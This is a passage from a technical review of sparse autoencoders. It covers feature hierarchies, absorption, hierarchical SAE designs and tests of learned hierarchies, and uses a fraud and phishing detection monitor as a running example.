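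The encoder directions of a child and its upper latent were nearly at right angles, so the child's tokens fall within the upper latent's because of which tokens exist, not because the two latents point the same way. Tools that group latents by the similarity of their vectors would miss these links.

Zhang and colleagues also showed that a hierarchy can appear where the data has none. They trained small SAEs on 12 artificial concepts, each a cluster of points that partly overlapped its neighbours. Some clusters lay on an inner circle and others on an outer one, and no cluster contained another. The latents for an inner concept covered 92–95% of its outward neighbour on average, while those for an outer concept covered only 70–73% of its inward neighbour, so the outer concepts looked like children of the inner ones.

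The shape of a latent's active region can produce this effect. A ReLU latent is active everywhere on one side of a flat boundary. Suppose two clusters lie in the same direction from the centre, one at distance 1 and the other at distance 2. A latent that is active beyond distance 0.5 in that direction covers both clusters, and one that is active beyond 1.5 covers only the outer cluster. No latent that is active beyond some distance in that direction can cover the inner cluster alone. If two types of fraud differed only in the size of their activations, the type with larger activations could look like a special case of the other.

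Such false parents also tend to get the wrong labels. In the artificial data, Zhang and colleagues selected the best latents for each concept and labelled them with whichever concept they fitted best. This label was wrong at least 80% of the time for concepts that looked like parents, compared with less than 5% for children. An analyst who names latents by looking at what activates them would mislabel the broad ones most often.

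### Combinations of latents as new concepts

FCA also defines the meet of two latents, which is the set of tokens on which both are active. Zhang and colleagues examined 120 pairs of latents that were active together at least five times as often as expected by chance. The meet was almost never the same as an existing latent, but for 31% of the pairs a rule described it with an F1 above 0.7. In one pair, one latent responded to forms of "add" and its translations, and the other to verbs of arranging and sorting. Both were active on verbs that mean to add, insert, attach or delete, a group that neither latent picks out alone.

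Subtraction worked much less well. A rule described the tokens that activate one latent but not the other in only 1–4% of cases. Co-activation does not guarantee meaning either, since the language model could not describe a pattern in 6 of the 120 meets.

A meet also can't be reliably recovered from its description alone. Zhang and colleagues took the tokens that fit a meet's description and looked up the node for those tokens. On average, only 19% of that node's tokens fit the description. For a meet described as farming terms, the lookup led to a latent for everyday nouns in German, French, Spanish and Portuguese. A monitor that uses a meet should therefore store the pair of latents as well as the description.

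Combinations of latents can partly make up for a concept that the SAE never saw in training. Zhang and colleagues tested this on photographs from ten classes, including tench, a freshwater fish. When the training data included tench, a single Top-K latent detected it with an F1 of 0.98. When they left tench out, the best combination of latents reached an F1 of 0.80. For ReLU SAEs, the combination was 94% precise but found only 61% of the tench photographs.

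A monitor might similarly recognise a new type of scam from latents for older ones. However, the researchers needed labelled photographs of tench to choose the combination. Anyone with labelled examples could also train a linear classifier on the original vectors. Such a classifier separated tench from the other classes almost perfectly, at least on its training photographs.

### Absorption as overlap

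The lattice can be used to check whether an absorbing latent, such as the one for "short", is narrower than the parent latent whose cases it takes over. Zhang and colleagues found 7,067 absorbing latents in 31 of the SAEs, and 99.99% of them were neither above nor below the parent in the lattice.

This number is less surprising than it looks, because absorption means that the parent latent is inactive where the other latent is active. A latent that always absorbs therefore can't lie inside the parent's region, even if its concept lies entirely inside the parent's concept. Better evidence is that about half of the absorbing latents' tokens don't start with the letter, so these latents represent concepts that overlap with the letter rather than special cases of it.

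In one SAE with about 4,000 latents, the main latent for tokens starting with s missed 682 such tokens in the test set. Another latent absorbed 306 of these. It responds to the letters "st" anywhere in a token, including in "estanding" and "RestController". Only 56% of the tokens it activates on start with s. Other absorbing latents respond to a word together with its translations, such as "home", "hogar" and "zuhause".

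Overlap is worse than nesting for a monitor. If an absorbing latent also responds to harmless text, adding it to the monitor would catch the missed frauds but also raise many false alarms.

The number of absorbing latents is another obstacle. In a 65,000-latent SAE with an L0 of 40, each letter had about 79 of them, and it took 26 to account for half of the absorbed tokens. Adding all of them would still not recover every token that a letter's node missed. Across the SAEs, only 19% of the missed tokens were cases of absorption. Some of the others were Indonesian verbs starting with "ber", whose first letter the language model itself represents weakly.

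A simpler remedy for Top-K SAEs may be to read each latent's score before the SAE discards all but the K highest. With K at 20, the parent's score was positive on 85–96% of the tokens where only the child was active, compared with 2–12% for a random latent. The parent had responded to the concept, but the SAE discarded it because other latents scored higher. Zhang and colleagues did not test how many false alarms a monitor using these scores would raise.

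### Sparsity and the breadth of parent latents

Raising L0 lets more latents be active at once, so a parent and child should be able to be active together. The table tracks each letter's main latent in Top-K SAEs, averaged over the 26 letters. A child is any other latent with at least half of its tokens in that letter.

| Latents | L0 | Chance that the parent is active when a child is | Parent's precision | Parent's F1 | Letters for which the parent is active on at least half of the tokens |
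|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 40 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 1.0 |
| 65,000 | 40 | 0.41 | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.3 |
| 65,000 | 160 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 1.0 |
| 65,000 | 640 | 0.99 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 8.9 |

In the wide SAE, the probability that the parent is active when its child is active rises from 0.41 to 0.91 and then to 0.99. By the last step this is no longer a real improvement, because the parent has become active on most tokens of about nine letters. Grandien and colleagues use the same conditional probability to score activation implication, but a latent active on every input would get a perfect score. The score therefore needs to be reported with the parent's precision.

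An L0 of 160 is the best of the three settings for the wide SAE, and separate work suggests a similar value. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.2 1B at many L0 values. On more than 100 classification tasks, probes limited to a few latents did best at an L0 of around 200.

Their experiments on artificial data show why a lower L0 does harm. In data with 11 features present on average, they limited an SAE to an L0 of 5. The SAE learned directions that mixed correlated features and reached a reconstruction error of 2.73. An SAE with the true directions had a higher error of 4.88 under the same limit, so training favours the wrong directions. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100.

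The best setting also depends on the concept and the size of the SAE. In the first 13 layers of Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues found the cleanest first-letter latents at an L0 of only 25 to 50, but they warned against treating this as an optimum because results varied by letter. The best detector of a letter in the table also comes from the small SAE at an L0 of 40. The SAE with the best latent for fraud may therefore not have the best latent for phishing.

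## Sparse autoencoders designed to keep a hierarchy

The standard SAE loss favours a phishing latent that replaces the fraud latent on phishing emails. Since 2025, several groups have changed the loss or the architecture so that the general latent stays active. Some designs also record which latent is the parent of which, so nobody has to work out the hierarchy afterwards.

### Matryoshka SAEs

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, named their design after Russian nesting dolls. The latents form an ordered list. The SAE rebuilds the activation from a short stretch at the start of the list, then from longer and longer stretches, and training adds up the errors:

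Σ ‖h − ĥ_m‖²

Here ĥ_m is the reconstruction from only the first m latents. In the main experiments, m took the values 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. A small extra term revives dead latents, which have stopped activating on any input. The SAE enforces sparsity with BatchTopK, a variant of Top-K that keeps the largest values across a batch of tokens, so some tokens can have more active latents than others.

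The fraud example shows why this discourages absorption. Suppose the fraud latent comes first in the list and the phishing latent second, and the SAE reconstructs each activation once from the fraud latent alone and once from both. If the latents have the separate directions p and c, the fraud latent alone leaves an error of 1 on phishing emails, or 0.4 on average. If the phishing latent has absorbed the fraud direction, the fraud latent does not activate on phishing emails, and the first reconstruction leaves an error of ‖p + c‖² = 2 on them, or 0.8 on average. The second reconstruction has no error in either case. Absorption therefore still uses one fewer active latent on phishing emails, but it doubles the error of the first reconstruction.

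This protection depends on where the latents are in the list. If fraud and phishing both fall between places 30,721 and 65,536, no reconstruction includes one without the other, so there is no extra penalty for absorption. The experiments fit this reasoning. As the number of nested sizes increased from three to five to ten, absorption decreased but reconstruction got worse.

The first latents also form a narrow dictionary, so they are prone to hedging. In the example, if the phishing latent is active only on phishing emails, the total error is lowest when the fraud latent points roughly along p + 0.3c. The fraud latent still includes some of c, though less than in an SAE with a single latent, where it points along p + 0.5c.

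Bussmann and colleagues first tested the design on artificial data with a tree of 20 features. The parent latents of a standard SAE turned off when their children were active, while those of the Matryoshka SAE stayed on. They then compared SAEs on a small model trained on children's stories. An SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent did not respond to "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had separate latents for "Lily" and "Sue", but also kept a latent for female names that still responded to both.

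The table shows the results for Gemma-2-2B at an L0 of 40, with 65,536 latents in each SAE.

| | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents needed to detect a first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Share of variance in the activations explained | 70% | 72% |

Matryoshka SAEs had slightly worse reconstruction and took about 50% longer to train. On 35 yes-or-no classification tasks, a classifier that could use only the most relevant latent did better with Matryoshka SAEs than with BatchTopK SAEs at every sparsity level. Matryoshka SAEs also did much better on two measures of how cleanly latents separate concepts, but those are the two measures that later failed Chanin's audit. In models trained on board games, where researchers know the true features of the board, Matryoshka SAEs recovered those features no better than other designs did.

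A Matryoshka SAE sorts latents from general to specific, but it doesn't record which specific latents belong under which general ones, such as phishing under fraud. When Bussmann and colleagues drew trees of latents from SAEs of increasing size, they had to infer each link between parent and child from how similarly the two latents behave on tokens where the child is active. Some latents had several parents, and the trees showed only the strongest one.

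Latents can also change from one training run to the next. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for a stable core by training Matryoshka SAEs with about 65,000 latents in seven successive cycles. After each cycle, they kept the few latents from the smallest reconstruction that together accounted for 90% of the estimated effect on the model's next-token predictions. The next cycle started with the encoder directions of those latents. Only 197 latents were in both of the last two selections. Each cycle inherited directions from the one before, so the overlap shows that these latents stayed useful, which is weaker evidence of stability than several independent runs finding the same ones.

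### A small SAE under each parent

Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, build the links into the network. They start from the geometry of Park and colleagues, in which a child's vector is its parent's vector plus a step. Their hierarchical SAE, or H-SAE, has an ordinary Top-K SAE at the top. Each of its latents has a small SAE attached, called an expert, which holds the latent's children. An expert runs only if its parent is among the k most active latents:

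ĥ = Σ (z_j D_j + U_j SAE_j(V_j h))

The sum runs over the k active parents. The first part, z_j D_j, is the parent's own contribution. In the second part, the matrix V_j reduces the activation to four or eight numbers, the expert SAE_j selects one child out of 16 or 64, and the matrix U_j maps the result back to full size. On a phishing email, the fraud latent would ideally contribute p and its expert would contribute c.

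The main part of the training loss is

‖h − ĥ‖² + 0.1‖h − ĥ_top‖²

where ĥ_top is the reconstruction from the parents alone. Without the second term, a parent could act as a mere switch for its expert and have no meaning of its own. Smaller terms encourage sparsity and discourage duplicate parents.

Muchane and colleagues trained H-SAEs on a billion activations from layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, collected by running the model on Wikipedia articles in many languages. The H-SAEs reconstructed activations better than Top-K SAEs with the same number of top-level latents, and one of them matched a standard SAE that needed four times the computation. Some of the gain probably comes from using more latents per token, since up to 32 child latents can be active in addition to the 32 active parents.

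First-letter absorption was lower in the H-SAEs than in the standard SAEs and grew more slowly with size. The H-SAEs also had fewer duplicate latents for different languages. Muchane and colleagues translated 1,000 English passages into French, Spanish and German and compared the eight most active latents on the last token of each version. For the H-SAE, the English and French sets differed by an average of 8.4 latents out of a possible 16, compared with 9.8 for the standard SAE. Both the absorption and the translation results mainly concern the parent latents.

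The evidence for the hierarchy consists of examples. One parent feature for marriage has child features for divorce, engagement and marriage, and a parent feature for the Bay Area has a child feature for Stanford. But divorce is not a kind of marriage, and Stanford is a place in the Bay Area, so these links seem to follow topics at least as much as is-a relations. A monitor that relied on them might find phishing grouped under banking because the two share a topic.

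An H-SAE ensures that every active child has an active parent by turning off any child whose parent is inactive. If the fraud latent doesn't activate on a phishing email, the phishing latent beneath it can't activate either. Using the children as a backup for the parent could help a monitor built on a standard SAE, but not one built on an H-SAE. The H-SAE also has only two levels, and each child has a single parent, so phishing would need one latent under fraud and another under impersonation. Each expert selects only one child at a time, so a message that is both a romance scam and a phishing attempt could activate only one of the two latents under fraud.

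### Choosing latents one after another

An ordinary encoder computes every latent's value directly from the activation. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, replace it with matching pursuit, an established algorithm from signal processing that picks one latent at a time. The residual r, the part of the activation still to explain, starts out as h minus a constant vector. Each step then does the following:

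1. Find the latent j whose direction D_j has the largest product with r.
2. Set its value to z_j = D_j·r.
3. Replace r with r − z_j D_j.

If D_j has length one, the new residual is at right angles to D_j, because D_j·(r − (D_j·r)D_j) = D_j·r − D_j·r = 0. The next latent therefore has to capture something the last one did not. This is much like a step from parent to child in Park and colleagues' theory.

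The encoder picks out a hierarchy only if the dictionary already has one. Suppose a phishing email's activation is 2p + c, where p is the fraud direction and c is the phishing direction. If the dictionary has a latent for each direction, the encoder picks the fraud latent first with a value of 2, which leaves c, and then the phishing latent with a value of 1. But training can instead produce a latent in the combined direction (2p + c)/√5. Its product with the activation is √5, or about 2.24, which is larger than the fraud latent's 2, so the encoder picks it first. Nothing is left over, so the fraud latent does not activate.

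On artificial data, training found such a dictionary. Costa and colleagues used 20 concepts, 11 of them parents, and gave three of the parents three children each. Standard and BatchTopK SAEs absorbed the parents. A Matryoshka SAE kept parents and children apart but made siblings point away from each other, which they did not do in the data. The matching-pursuit SAE recovered both the parent-child and sibling relations as long as concepts on the same level were not too similar.

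Costa and colleagues tested the design mainly on image models, where it reconstructed activations better than other SAEs with the same number of active latents. An analyst can also increase the number of active latents after training, and each added latent can only reduce the reconstruction error, whereas a Top-K SAE's reconstructions may get worse when K changes.

The matching-pursuit SAE's success on artificial trees did not carry over to the first-letter test. In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) trained several SAE designs on GPT-2 Small. The matching-pursuit SAE had the best reconstruction, but it showed clearly more absorption and splitting than a plain Top-K SAE, and its latents were harder to interpret. Costa and colleagues wanted to test what an SAE finds when its encoder assumes a hierarchy. They did not present their design as a better general-purpose SAE, and they warned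 that the assumption may suit some data poorly.

### Learning the tree during training

An H-SAE gives every parent the same number of children, set before training begins. A more flexible design would learn the parent-child links along with the latents. *From Atoms to Trees* (Luo, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) does this across a series of SAEs, and the links form a forest, or set of trees. Cao and colleagues propose Tree SAE, which puts the tree inside a single SAE.

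Cao and colleagues begin by criticising activation coverage, the usual test for identifying parents. This is the same measure that Grandien and colleagues use, of how often a parent is active when its child is. Cao and colleagues examined one latent that was active on 20% of all tokens and had no recognisable meaning, yet had perfect coverage of most of the narrower latents they could interpret. Zhang and colleagues had the same problem when most of the links in their lattice led to wide latents.

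Excluding such latents is not enough. Another latent was active mostly on time words, such as "today" and "morning". Coverage correctly gave it a child for a narrower group of time words. It also wrongly gave it a child for political words, such as "Republican" and "Democrat", because the time latent was weakly active on them and coverage counts any activity above zero.

Cao and colleagues therefore add a reconstruction condition, which requires the parent and the child both to help rebuild the child's concept. They score it as

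S = min(D*·D_child, D*·D_parent)

where D* is the direction of the child's concept. To estimate D*, they train a linear probe to tell the tokens that activate the child from all others. For example, if the direction for phishing is (p + c)/√2, a fraud latent along p and a phishing latent along c each have a product of 0.71 with it, so S is 0.71. A latent that is active everywhere but points in an unrelated direction has a product of 0, and S is 0 however good its coverage is.

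Neither condition is enough alone. If the phishing latent absorbs the fraud direction and points along (p + c)/√2, S is still 0.71, although the fraud latent no longer activates on phishing emails. Only coverage reveals the problem. Cao and colleagues give a real case in which the reconstruction condition would pick the wrong parent, because a latent for number prefixes such as "Mon" and "Poly" was closer to the probe for Monday than the latent for time was. Since D* comes from the tokens that activate the child latent, a high score on the reconstruction condition shows only that the two latents fit together, and both could still differ from the human concept.

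Tree SAE enforces coverage with a gate. The latents are divided into two or four layers, and each latent below the first layer either has one parent in a higher layer or is free-standing. For a latent i with parent a, the final value is

z*_i = z_i if z*_a > 0, and 0 otherwise

The loss is almost the same as for a Matryoshka SAE:

Σ_l ‖h − (ĥ₁ + … + ĥ_l)‖²

where ĥ_l is the contribution of layer l. The gate and the loss depend on each other. With the gate alone, a parent could open the way for a child and contribute almost nothing itself, because the child could rebuild the concept without help. Scoring the first layer separately removes this option, since a parent that is active on phishing emails but points in an unrelated direction adds error there. For a simplified case with one parent and one child, Cao and colleagues prove that training leads either to a high S or to a parent that represents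 the child's concept by itself.

A gate can also kill latents, because a child under a rarely active parent gets few chances to learn. Every few thousand steps, the training procedure therefore moves dead children to other parents. For each parent, it adds up the loss on the tokens where that parent is active to get a total, C. It then distributes the children so that the smallest value of C per child is as large as possible. Suppose fraud, travel and weather have totals of 12, 6 and 2, and there are four children to place. Fraud gets three, travel gets one and weather gets none, so C per child is 4 for fraud and 6 for travel. Giving fraud and travel two children each would lower the smallest value to 3.

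In a test with four layers, this procedure left almost no latents dead, while 8% of the latents in one layer stayed dead without it. Cao and colleagues still list dead latents as a weakness of the design and suggest that a softer gate might help.

The main comparison of Tree SAEs with other designs used SAEs with 24,576 latents for GPT-2 Small. Tree SAEs had about as little absorption and splitting as Matryoshka SAEs and reconstructed activations better. The children of one parent were active together less than 3% of the time, so they seem to cover different cases. Tree SAEs also had many more parent-child pairs in which both latents were among the five closest to the child's probe. This measure is nearly the same as the condition Tree SAEs were built to satisfy, so the result shows that the training works as intended but not that the pairs match a human hierarchy. Some of the built-in pairs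 still fail the condition. The gate and the limit of one parent per latent have the same drawbacks as in the H-SAE.

### Penalising redundant latents without a tree

An SAE may not need a hierarchy if the only aim is a fraud latent that stays active on phishing emails. *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty to an ordinary SAE for splitting one concept across similar latents.

The penalty treats each latent's values across a batch of texts as a vector and adds up the lengths of these vectors. Suppose fraud appears in two texts. If a single latent has the value 1 on both, its length is √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.41. If each text has its own latent with the value 1, each latent has length 1, and the total is 2. The usual sparsity penalty is 2 in both cases.

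Adding up these lengths for all pairs would push unrelated concepts together, so the penalty applies only to latents with similar directions:

(1/n) Σ ρ_i² (‖Z_i‖ + ‖Z_j‖)

Here n is the number of latents, and Z_i contains the values of latent i across the batch. Latent j is the one whose decoder direction is closest to that of latent i, and ρ_i is the cosine between the two directions, or zero if the cosine is negative.

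For ten frauds, four of them phishing, the lengths add up to 5.16 if the latents are separate and 5.28 if the phishing latent has fully absorbed the fraud direction. This difference is too small to discourage absorption much, and the sum dips to about 4.88 in between, so penalizing the lengths alone would favor partial absorption. Jin and colleagues derive a condition for the sum to rise with absorption, and it held in 88% of the 4,555 absorption pairs they checked. In the fraud example, the difference in penalty comes mostly from the factor ρ², which is 0 for the separate latents and 0.5 for the absorbed ones, making the penalties 0 and 2.64.

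An earlier design, OrtSAE, penalises similar directions without using the activations and gets much of the same benefit. The table gives the absorption rates that Jin and colleagues report for SAEs with an average of 100 active latents. The Gemma-2-2B figures are averages over five training runs.

| Model | BatchTopK | OrtSAE | C2R | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.191 | 0.082 | 0.066 | 0.036 |
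| Llama-3-8B | 0.147 | 0.098 | 0.041 | 0.035 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.007 | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.003 |

Jin and colleagues' figures show that C2R has the lowest absorption on only one of the two larger models, Qwen3-8B, although they write that it has the lowest on both. No design has much absorption on Qwen3-8B. On Gemma-2-2B, Matryoshka's absorption is clearly lower than C2R's, and the confidence intervals of C2R and OrtSAE overlap. The argument for C2R is that it preserves the model's predictions better when the reconstruction replaces the original activation, but on Gemma-2-2B its advantage over Matryoshka is small (0.963 against 0.960, where 1 is perfect).

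A stronger penalty further reduced absorption on Gemma-2-2B, to 0.043, but began to worsen reconstruction. Jin and colleagues also warn that the penalty may suppress latents for distinct concepts with similar directions. C2R still produces a flat list of features, so a monitor could rely on its fraud latent more than on a standard autoencoder's, but someone would have to find the narrower latents separately.

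### The designs side by side

Grandien and colleagues distinguish designs that impose a hierarchy explicitly from those in which it arises as a side effect of training. They add that researchers have not agreed on the criteria for a meaningful hierarchy, which makes rigorous comparison difficult. Nearly all the absorption results below come from the first-letter test, and most come from the developers of the design being tested.

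| Design | Structure | Imposed or emergent | Largest model in these tests | Absorption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka SAE | Ordered groups without links | Emergent | Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B | 0.05, against 0.49 for BatchTopK (Gemma-2-2B, L0 of 40) |
| H-SAE | Tree with two levels | Imposed | Gemma-2-2B | Lower than Top-K |
| Matching-pursuit SAE | No recorded links | Emergent | GPT-2 Small, several image models | Higher than Top-K on GPT-2 Small |
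| Tree SAE | Tree with two or four layers | Imposed, with links that change during training | GPT-2 Small | Lower than Top-K, similar to Matryoshka |
| C2R | Flat list | Neither | Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B | 0.066, against 0.191 for BatchTopK (Gemma-2-2B, L0 of 100) |

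## Tests of whether learned hierarchies are meaningful

Developers of hierarchical SAEs have mostly supported their hierarchies with selected examples and the first-letter test. Grandien and colleagues instead set out seven requirements that any hierarchy of latents should meet, and tested six kinds of SAE against them. They trained all the SAEs on images, so their results are better evidence of what can go wrong in a learned hierarchy than of how often it goes wrong in text.

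### Seven requirements

For a hierarchy to be meaningful, each latent should correspond to a concept people can understand, a child should be more specific than its parent, and the children of one parent should resemble each other. Grandien and colleagues measure how specific a latent is without labels by averaging the similarity between the images that activate it, giving more weight to those that activate it strongly. Pictures of tennis rackets are more alike than pictures of tennis, so a racket latent should score higher than a tennis latent. A parent and child pass the test if the child scores higher, which would happen half the time by chance.

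They checked this measure on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with a known hierarchy of classes, using the class labels in place of latents. About 94% of the parent-child pairs passed. But unlike the classes, which are all coherent, a latent may respond to unrelated images. Such a latent also gets a low score, so a low score can reflect noise rather than an abstract concept.

The other four requirements concern activations on individual inputs. Write a_p for the activation of a parent and a_c for that of a child. An active child should come with an active parent, which is the activation implication described earlier:

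P(a_p > 0 | a_c > 0)

When both are active, the parent should be at least as strong as the child:

P(a_p ≥ a_c | a_p > 0 and a_c > 0)

An active parent should often come with at least one active child:

P(a_c > 0 for some child c | a_p > 0)

Finally, the strengths should rise together. The score is the rank correlation between the parent and its strongest child, over all inputs on which at least one child is active:

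ρ(a_p, max a_c)

It is 1 if both put the inputs in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite. Grandien and colleagues expect the requirements on strength to hold on average, not for every input. For a picture of an egg, for example, a model may reasonably have higher confidence in "egg" than in "chicken".

A monitor that reads only the fraud latent depends most on implication, because it cannot raise an alarm when that latent is inactive. If its threshold is above zero, the fraud latent must also activate strongly on every kind of fraud. This parent latent can still be weaker than its child, since each latent can have its own threshold. Their activations don't have to rise together either, because a fraud latent with the same high value on every fraud would miss nothing. The refinement score matters mainly after an alarm, when someone wants to know what kind of fraud it is. None of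 the four scores measures false alarms.

### Building a graph from co-activation

Most of the six designs do not record which latent is the parent of which. Grandien and colleagues therefore inferred the links with a method that Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026) introduced in *CFM* for concepts in patches of images. For a possible parent p and child c, it computes

C = (sum of a_c over inputs where both are active) / (sum of a_c over all inputs where c is active)

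and draws a link from p to c if C reaches 0.9. This is the implication score with more weight on inputs where the child is strong. Suppose a phishing latent has the values 8, 6, 5 and 1 on four emails, and the fraud latent is active on the first three. Then C is 19/20, or 0.95, and the pair gets a link, although the plain implication score is only 0.75.

To clean up the graph, Grandien and colleagues ignored latents that were active on fewer than 20 of the 500,000 images used to build it. They removed parents with more than about 300 children, which are usually noisy latents that are active on almost everything. They also removed groups with fewer than five latents below the top one, and any direct link that a longer path made redundant.

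The method selects pairs for high implication, so a high implication score in the finished graph is not evidence of a good SAE. If the phishing latent has fully absorbed the fraud direction, the fraud latent does not activate on phishing emails and the pair never enters the graph. This absorption shrinks the graph without lowering its score. The method can also link unrelated concepts, as Cao and colleagues found on text.

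### Six kinds of SAE on images

The comparison included a plain Top-K SAE, the Matryoshka SAE of Bussmann and colleagues, the H-SAE and the matching-pursuit SAE. It also included a design that penalises separate groups of latents by different amounts, and a second Matryoshka variant that nests levels of sparsity instead of dictionary sizes. This variant rebuilds each activation from its 64 strongest latents, then its 128 strongest, and so on up to the whole dictionary.

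Grandien and colleagues trained each design on the outputs of CLIP, which learned from images with captions, and DINOv2, which learned from images alone. They also used the internal activations of Gemma-4 E2B, a language model that accepts images. Nearly all the SAEs had 6,144 latents, and the evaluation kept at most 64 active at a time. The table shows averages over three training runs on CLIP. Depth is counted from 1 at the top level, so a depth of 2 means parents and children but no grandchildren.

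| Design | Latents in the graph | Links | Greatest depth | Latents at depth 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-K | 2,120 | 3,011 | 3.7 | 80 |
| Separate groups | 974 | 2,641 | 2.7 | 3 |
| Matryoshka, nested sizes | 1,012 | 1,683 | 3.0 | 2 |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity | 3,341 | 6,170 | 5.7 | 1,147 |
| H-SAE | 6,137 | 5,776 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Matching pursuit | 0 | 0 | – | – |

About a third of the Top-K SAE's latents formed a hierarchy, although it was not designed to have one. In this hierarchy, siblings were alike and children were usually more specific than their parents. But parents often activated more weakly than their children, and often activated without any child. The Matryoshka SAE with nested sizes had more consistent activations, but its children were about equally likely to be more or less specific than their parents.

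Only the variant with nested sparsity regularly produced trees with more than two levels. In one of its trees, a latent for birds had a child for chickens, which had children for roosters, hens and eggs. The bird latent also had a child for angels, presumably because they have wings. Another parent covered swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards tables. These don't all look alike, but CLIP learned from captions, which use the word "pool" for at least two of them.

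The depth of 5.7 overstates how much this variant learned. Only about 26 of its 3,341 latents were at depth 5 or 6. Specificity increased clearly from the first level to the second but hardly at all after that. For about 1,700 latents, the overlap with the closest sibling (the inputs that activate both, divided by those that activate either) was more than one half. Many of the lower levels may therefore contain near-duplicates rather than finer concepts.

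The H-SAE has a fixed tree of 361 parents with 16 children each, so its size and depth are design choices, not findings. Its children were almost never more specific than their parents, probably because many children had no coherent meaning and the specificity measure cannot distinguish incoherent latents from abstract ones. For example, one parent responded to kitchens and living rooms, but its children had no clear connection to either. Grandien and colleagues therefore blame the quality of the child latents more than the idea of a fixed tree. Some children were easy to interpret in the H-SAEs that Muchane and colleagues trained on text, so this failure may not extend to language.

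The matching-pursuit SAE had the best reconstruction on CLIP, leaving 6% of the variance unexplained compared with 11% for Top-K. But its graph was empty, probably because its encoder seldom picks two similar latents for the same input. Grandien and colleagues obtained a graph of about 500 latents by using a different measure of similarity. The parents in this graph activated at least as strongly as their children in 94% of the cases where both were active, but they were active in only 12% of the cases where a child was. A monitor that relied on those parents would miss most of what their children detect.

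The ranking of the designs was similar for all three image models and for different thresholds on C. This suggests that the problems come from how the SAEs learn and not from one unusual set of activations.

### Soft absorption

An SAE can satisfy implication perfectly and still be unreliable for monitoring, because in soft absorption the parent feature stays active when the child feature is active but gets weaker as the child gets stronger.

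The partly absorbed arrangement that Chanin and colleagues derived is an example. Let p again be the direction for fraud and c the direction for what distinguishes phishing. Suppose four messages are equally clear frauds, with activations 5p + sc, where s measures how strongly each resembles phishing. If the fraud latent has the encoder direction p − 0.4c, its value is 5 − 0.4s. The phishing latent has the value s.

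| Message | Phishing latent | Fraud latent | Alarm at a threshold of 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake invoice | 0 | 5.0 | yes |
| Faint phishing email | 1 | 4.6 | yes |
| Typical phishing email | 4 | 3.4 | yes |
| Blatant phishing email | 8 | 1.8 | no |

The fraud latent is active on all three phishing emails, so the implication score is 1. But its activation is at least as strong as the phishing latent's on only one of them, and the rank correlation is −1. The monitor misses the most blatant case. A threshold below 1.8 would catch it but might also flag harmless messages on which the fraud latent is weakly active. A linear probe along p would score all four messages 5.

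If the phishing latent's decoder direction is c + 0.4p, the reconstruction is still perfect, so the reconstruction error would not reveal the problem.

In the experiments, the average correlation between parent and child strengths was above zero for every design with a graph, so soft absorption is not universal. But every design had a substantial number of parents with a negative correlation. The Matryoshka designs reduced ordinary absorption but did not eliminate soft absorption, and depth in the hierarchy made no clear difference. Some negative correlations could be harmless, as in the egg example, and the score does not distinguish these from faults of the SAE.

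Grandien and colleagues suggest that an SAE with consistent activations might be more useful than a sparser one without them. The lattice results on Gemma-2-2B support this with respect to implication, but the parent eventually became active on too many unrelated tokens.

### Comparable tests on text

Luo and colleagues measured some of the same properties on text from Gemma-2-2B. They trained four SAEs together, with 2,048 to 16,384 latents, and linked each latent to a parent in the next smaller SAE. An extra term in the loss,

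‖(parent's contribution) − (sum of its children's contributions)‖²

encourages each parent to match its children taken together. To test the links, they predicted that a parent would be active whenever at least one of its children was, and counted the parents for which this was wrong. The count was 21.3 with the full method and 29.7 without the extra term. If these are counts per token, as seems likely, even the lower one is large, because only about 50 latents are active per token in each SAE.

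In Luo and colleagues' hierarchy, parents were active alongside their children more often than in a hierarchy made by linking four separately trained SAEs, but they caution that an active child does not guarantee an active parent. They also asked a language model whether the texts that most strongly activate a parent and child showed a valid hierarchical relation, and it accepted more pairs from their method. This tests whether the links are meaningful, but texts that strongly activate a parent cannot show where it fails to activate.

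A convincing test also needs false hierarchies for comparison. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues made some from WordNet families by replacing a family's children with children from other families. None of 500 such replacements gave as strong a correlation as the real families on either of their two main measures. An alternative measure failed the same test, which shows that the control can reject a bad measure.

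The standard absorption score poorly predicts how often a parent latent fails to fire on tokens it should detect. Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.15, across the SAEs in their lattice study, between the absorption rate and the share of a letter's tokens that the parent misses.

### Synthetic data with a known hierarchy

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, avoid the problem of unknown concepts by generating artificial activations from a known hierarchy. Their standard dataset has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 present at a time. Of these features, 10,880 belong to 128 trees, in which each parent has four children and there are three levels below the top. Siblings never appear together. A child's strength depends on its parent's:

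c_child ← c_child · c_parent / (average c_parent)

If the parent is absent, c_parent is 0 and the child disappears too. If the parent is at half its average strength, the child's strength is halved. In this data, a child always implies its parent and their strengths tend to rise together, so if an SAE breaks either pattern, the error comes from the SAE.

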